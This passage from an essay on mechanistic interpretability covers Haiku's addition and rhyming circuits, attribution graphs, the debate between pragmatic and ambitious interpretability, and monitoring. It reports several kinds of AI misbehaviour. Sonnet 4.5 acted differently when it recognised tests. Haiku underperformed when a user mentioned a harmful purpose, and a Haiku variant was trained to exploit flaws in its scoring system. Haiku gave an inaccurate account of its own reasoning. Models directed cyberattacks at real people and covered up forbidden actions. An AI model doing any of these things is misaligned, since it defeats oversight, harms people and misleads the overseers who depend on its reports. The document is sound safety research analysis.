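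### How Haiku adds and rhymes

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer and leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits and leads from a feature for "6 and 9" to one for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the estimate but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. When they suppressed those for the final 9, it answered 91, which fits this pattern less well because adding 6 to 6 would give a number ending in 2. When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the school method of carrying the one.

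The network's layout helps explain why it has a feature for "6 and 9". Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, whose answers are 4 and 6. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so the network needs intermediate features.

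Haiku's architecture rules out one way of adding, which is a small exception to the claim in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that understanding a language model's architecture "doesn't even begin to tell us" what roles its weights play. But nobody could have worked out from the architecture that Haiku estimates a sum's approximate size and its last digit separately, let alone which weights do so. The claim seems right for nearly everything else the model does.

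The rhyming case uses the same "grab it" couplet as the later autoencoder study. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that led up to "habit". The same kind of change at any other token did not affect the rhyme. In 25 other poems, the team activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended in the chosen word 70 percent of the time. The team found such features in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder had missed them or because Haiku doesn't always plan ahead.

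### One prompt or the whole design?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from these successes. Many failures involve attention. When Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it chose B. The graph traced this answer back to the letter in the question but did not show how Haiku identified the right year, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. Anthropic has since extended the method to cover part of this. Nearly everything in the graph for a garbled request for a password-stealing program was unexplained error.

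A successful attribution graph explains one run of the model. Its weights are general, but its activations, attention patterns and error terms are specific to that prompt. For bubble sort, the equivalent is a list of the swaps that turned 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 into 1, 4, 2, 3, 5. This list is more informative than a record of the numbers' positions because it shows how each number reached its position, but it doesn't show that the largest number always ends up last. Ameisen and colleagues accept this limitation, writing that they offer only "a locally valid attribution graph", whereas the field aims for an account that is valid everywhere.

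To infer a model's design from a single run, researchers have to show that the same mechanism recurs in other runs. For addition, the evidence of this is good. The team recorded the relevant features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the connections between them mostly made sense across the whole set. The "6 and 9" feature also turned up in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995, and Haiku can work out the year by adding the volume number to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 and 9", Haiku predicted 1998.

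Other mechanisms recur less clearly. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features that seemed independent of language, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active in all of them. Each feature covered a narrower kind of context. A researcher who generalised from one of these graphs would have been wrong about several of the others.

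Even for a single prompt, the substitute only roughly matches the real model. When the team disturbed a feature, the effects in the two were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. Experiments on the real model are therefore essential, but they usually test groups of features, which is much coarser than the graph's predictions.

### A small set of reportable states

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, begin instead with a claim about how the whole model is organised. They argue that a language model has a small set of internal representations that it can report and use flexibly in reasoning, and a much larger amount of automatic processing underneath. They compare this to the way people can describe a plan to go shopping but not how they keep their balance.

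They find these representations with the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change to each number in an earlier activation would change each number later in the network. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains that the lens averages these tables over many token positions to produce one fixed table per layer. Applying the table to an activation indicates which words that activation makes the model more ready to produce, whether or not the model produces them. An improved version sorts the activations into clusters and discards those that give poor readings.

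According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can report the concepts the lens finds when asked what it is thinking about, and can bring a concept into this set on request. It is less able to report its other representations. This arrangement emerged in training without anyone designing it.

A lens reading at one token gives knowledge of an internal state. The division into reportable and automatic processing, if it holds up, gives very coarse design-level knowledge. It shows roughly where some information is available, but not what algorithm uses it. The division may explain why Haiku described its own addition wrongly, since the method it actually used could belong to the automatic part. In that case, a monitor that reads only the reportable part would miss some of what determines a model's answers.

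### Four things people want from interpretability

*Detecting a bad state as it occurs* mainly requires reading states and having evidence that a particular reading accompanies bad behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic found, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the rate of misaligned behaviour in its tests had dropped to zero. The model had become good at noticing tests. Without needing to know how the model recognised them, Anthropic's researchers pushed its activations away from directions associated with being tested, and some misaligned behaviour returned.

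An internal state can be informative about a model without helping overseers detect when a problem occurs. Lindsey and colleagues examined the Haiku variant whose hidden motive was to exploit flaws in its scoring system. Features for these flaws were active in every conversation with a user, so overseers could not use them to tell which answers the flaws had affected.

*Finding the cause of a failure* requires reading the internal state and knowing the part of the design that connects that state to the behaviour. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the same variant answered "chocolate", because the scoring system supposedly favoured chocolate in recipes. An investigator who had seen only the features representing the scoring system's flaws would naturally have blamed them. The graph showed that they contributed only weakly and that training had mostly tied "chocolate" directly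 to ordinary cooking features. Suppressing the flaw features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so both paths mattered.

The relevant part of the design can be small. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to 48 percent when the user mentioned a harmful purpose. Adjusting a single feature connected with refusal restored most of the lost accuracy. This locates the cause well enough to act on, but does not explain how the feature lowers accuracy.

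*Forecasting behaviour on new inputs* requires knowledge that holds across states, because nobody can run the model on inputs they haven't thought of. Ordinary testing also produces forecasts, but they rely on new inputs resembling the tested ones. A design-level explanation is most valuable when new inputs differ from those. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. This implies that Haiku will tend to invent facts about people whose names are familiar from training but about whom it has little information. Lindsey and colleagues traced one such case, in which Haiku invented a paper by a researcher with a familiar name. Leo Gao and colleagues provide better evidence that forecasting works, because they used their sparse bracket circuit to predict mistakes before looking for them.

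*Guarantees* require the most understanding, because they need an invariant that covers every permitted input, which no number of state readings can establish. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. They also found that small unexplained errors accumulate and make compact proofs difficult, so graphs with many error terms may be hard to use in such proofs. No one has a comparable proof for a production model. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

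### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", a passage quoted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*. He thought extremely capable systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and wanted something like a medical scan that could find a tendency to deceive or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. This is a goal of detection and diagnosis, but Amodei expected to reach it through research on features and circuits.

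Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied a month later, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that this research took the wrong approach. They doubt that anyone can reduce a model of perhaps a terabyte to an explanation a person can grasp, which is close to Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compression. They also point to disappointing results, such as one team's months of work on how DeepMind's model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, which produced an account that held only partly when the format changed. Hendrycks and Hiscott would instead study large-scale patterns of activation, such as a direction for honesty, and learn to control them, much as meteorologists predict the weather without tracking every molecule.

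This is an argument for coarse-grained descriptions, but as with cellular automata, the simple descriptions that exist may not be the ones an overseer needs. A direction for honesty may work on the examples used to find it but fail on a new kind of lie, and some knowledge of the mechanism would help predict when it will fail. Progress in understanding mechanisms has indeed been slow, but that is stronger evidence against expecting a complete account soon than against studying mechanisms at all.

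Neel Nanda, who led the work on addition modulo 113, came to agree with part of this. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda says he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give robust guarantees. That December, his team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from reverse engineering to problems it considers directly relevant to making advanced AI go well. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. It also recommends "method minimalism", which means first trying simple methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail.

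Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI trained the sparse transformers, defended the original goal within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares understanding a mechanism to using a proper debugger instead of printing values and guessing. Understanding the mechanism matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as with an honest model and one that only pretends to be honest. He also expects real understanding to carry over better to future systems, and thinks the field can measure progress by whether it finds simpler circuits that pass stricter tests.

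The two programmes partly aim at different tasks. Nanda's team can make progress on detection and on finding causes without a full account of any model, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. Gao's debugger would also help find causes, but of the two, only his programme could eventually support guarantees or forecasts far outside the tested range. Nanda and Gao disagree about whether a full account is achievable. The evidence from production models currently favours Nanda, since even the best graphs explain a minority of prompts and only part of each. Gao's best results come from small sparse models, which are weak evidence of how hard large models will be to explain.

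*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 reply, argues that the pragmatic programme will crowd out understanding even if nobody intends it to. Its reasoning is that interpretability methods are resource-intensive but have to beat less demanding methods that never look inside the model, so the projects that survive are those that score well rather than those that explain anything. It says natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because they can invent content and don't show which part of an activation produced the text. The argument has some merit, since a correct account of how Haiku adds would score worse than a calculator on almost any benchmark. But ambitious researchers also need a way to find out that they are wrong. They could test their predictions about new interventions or inputs, which wouldn't require the work to be useful immediately.

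Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) add evidence for the ambitious side in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reporting that the neurons in language models are easier to understand than most researchers had assumed. They sort the cases in which a neuron matters by the small circuits it takes part in. One neuron, for instance, mostly concerns Colorado but has a rare second role connected with tornadoes. They then test their descriptions, partly by predicting the neuron's activations. If this works broadly, researchers could check descriptions of role and predictions of state against each other, which scores like OpenAI's from 2023 did not allow by themselves. Short descriptions of single neurons would still not explain how millions of them work together.

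Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards the pragmatic position. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of models' mechanisms, and now prioritises work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Two of the main tasks are monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Finding these causes has become urgent because Claude and other systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team continues some basic research on how models reason and generalise.

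Lindsey also gives a reason why the methods that take less work may not stay ahead. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The less a model writes down, the more an overseer has to gain from reading its activations. But the overseer also has less written reasoning to check those readings against, and would depend more on experiments that change a state and check the predicted effect.
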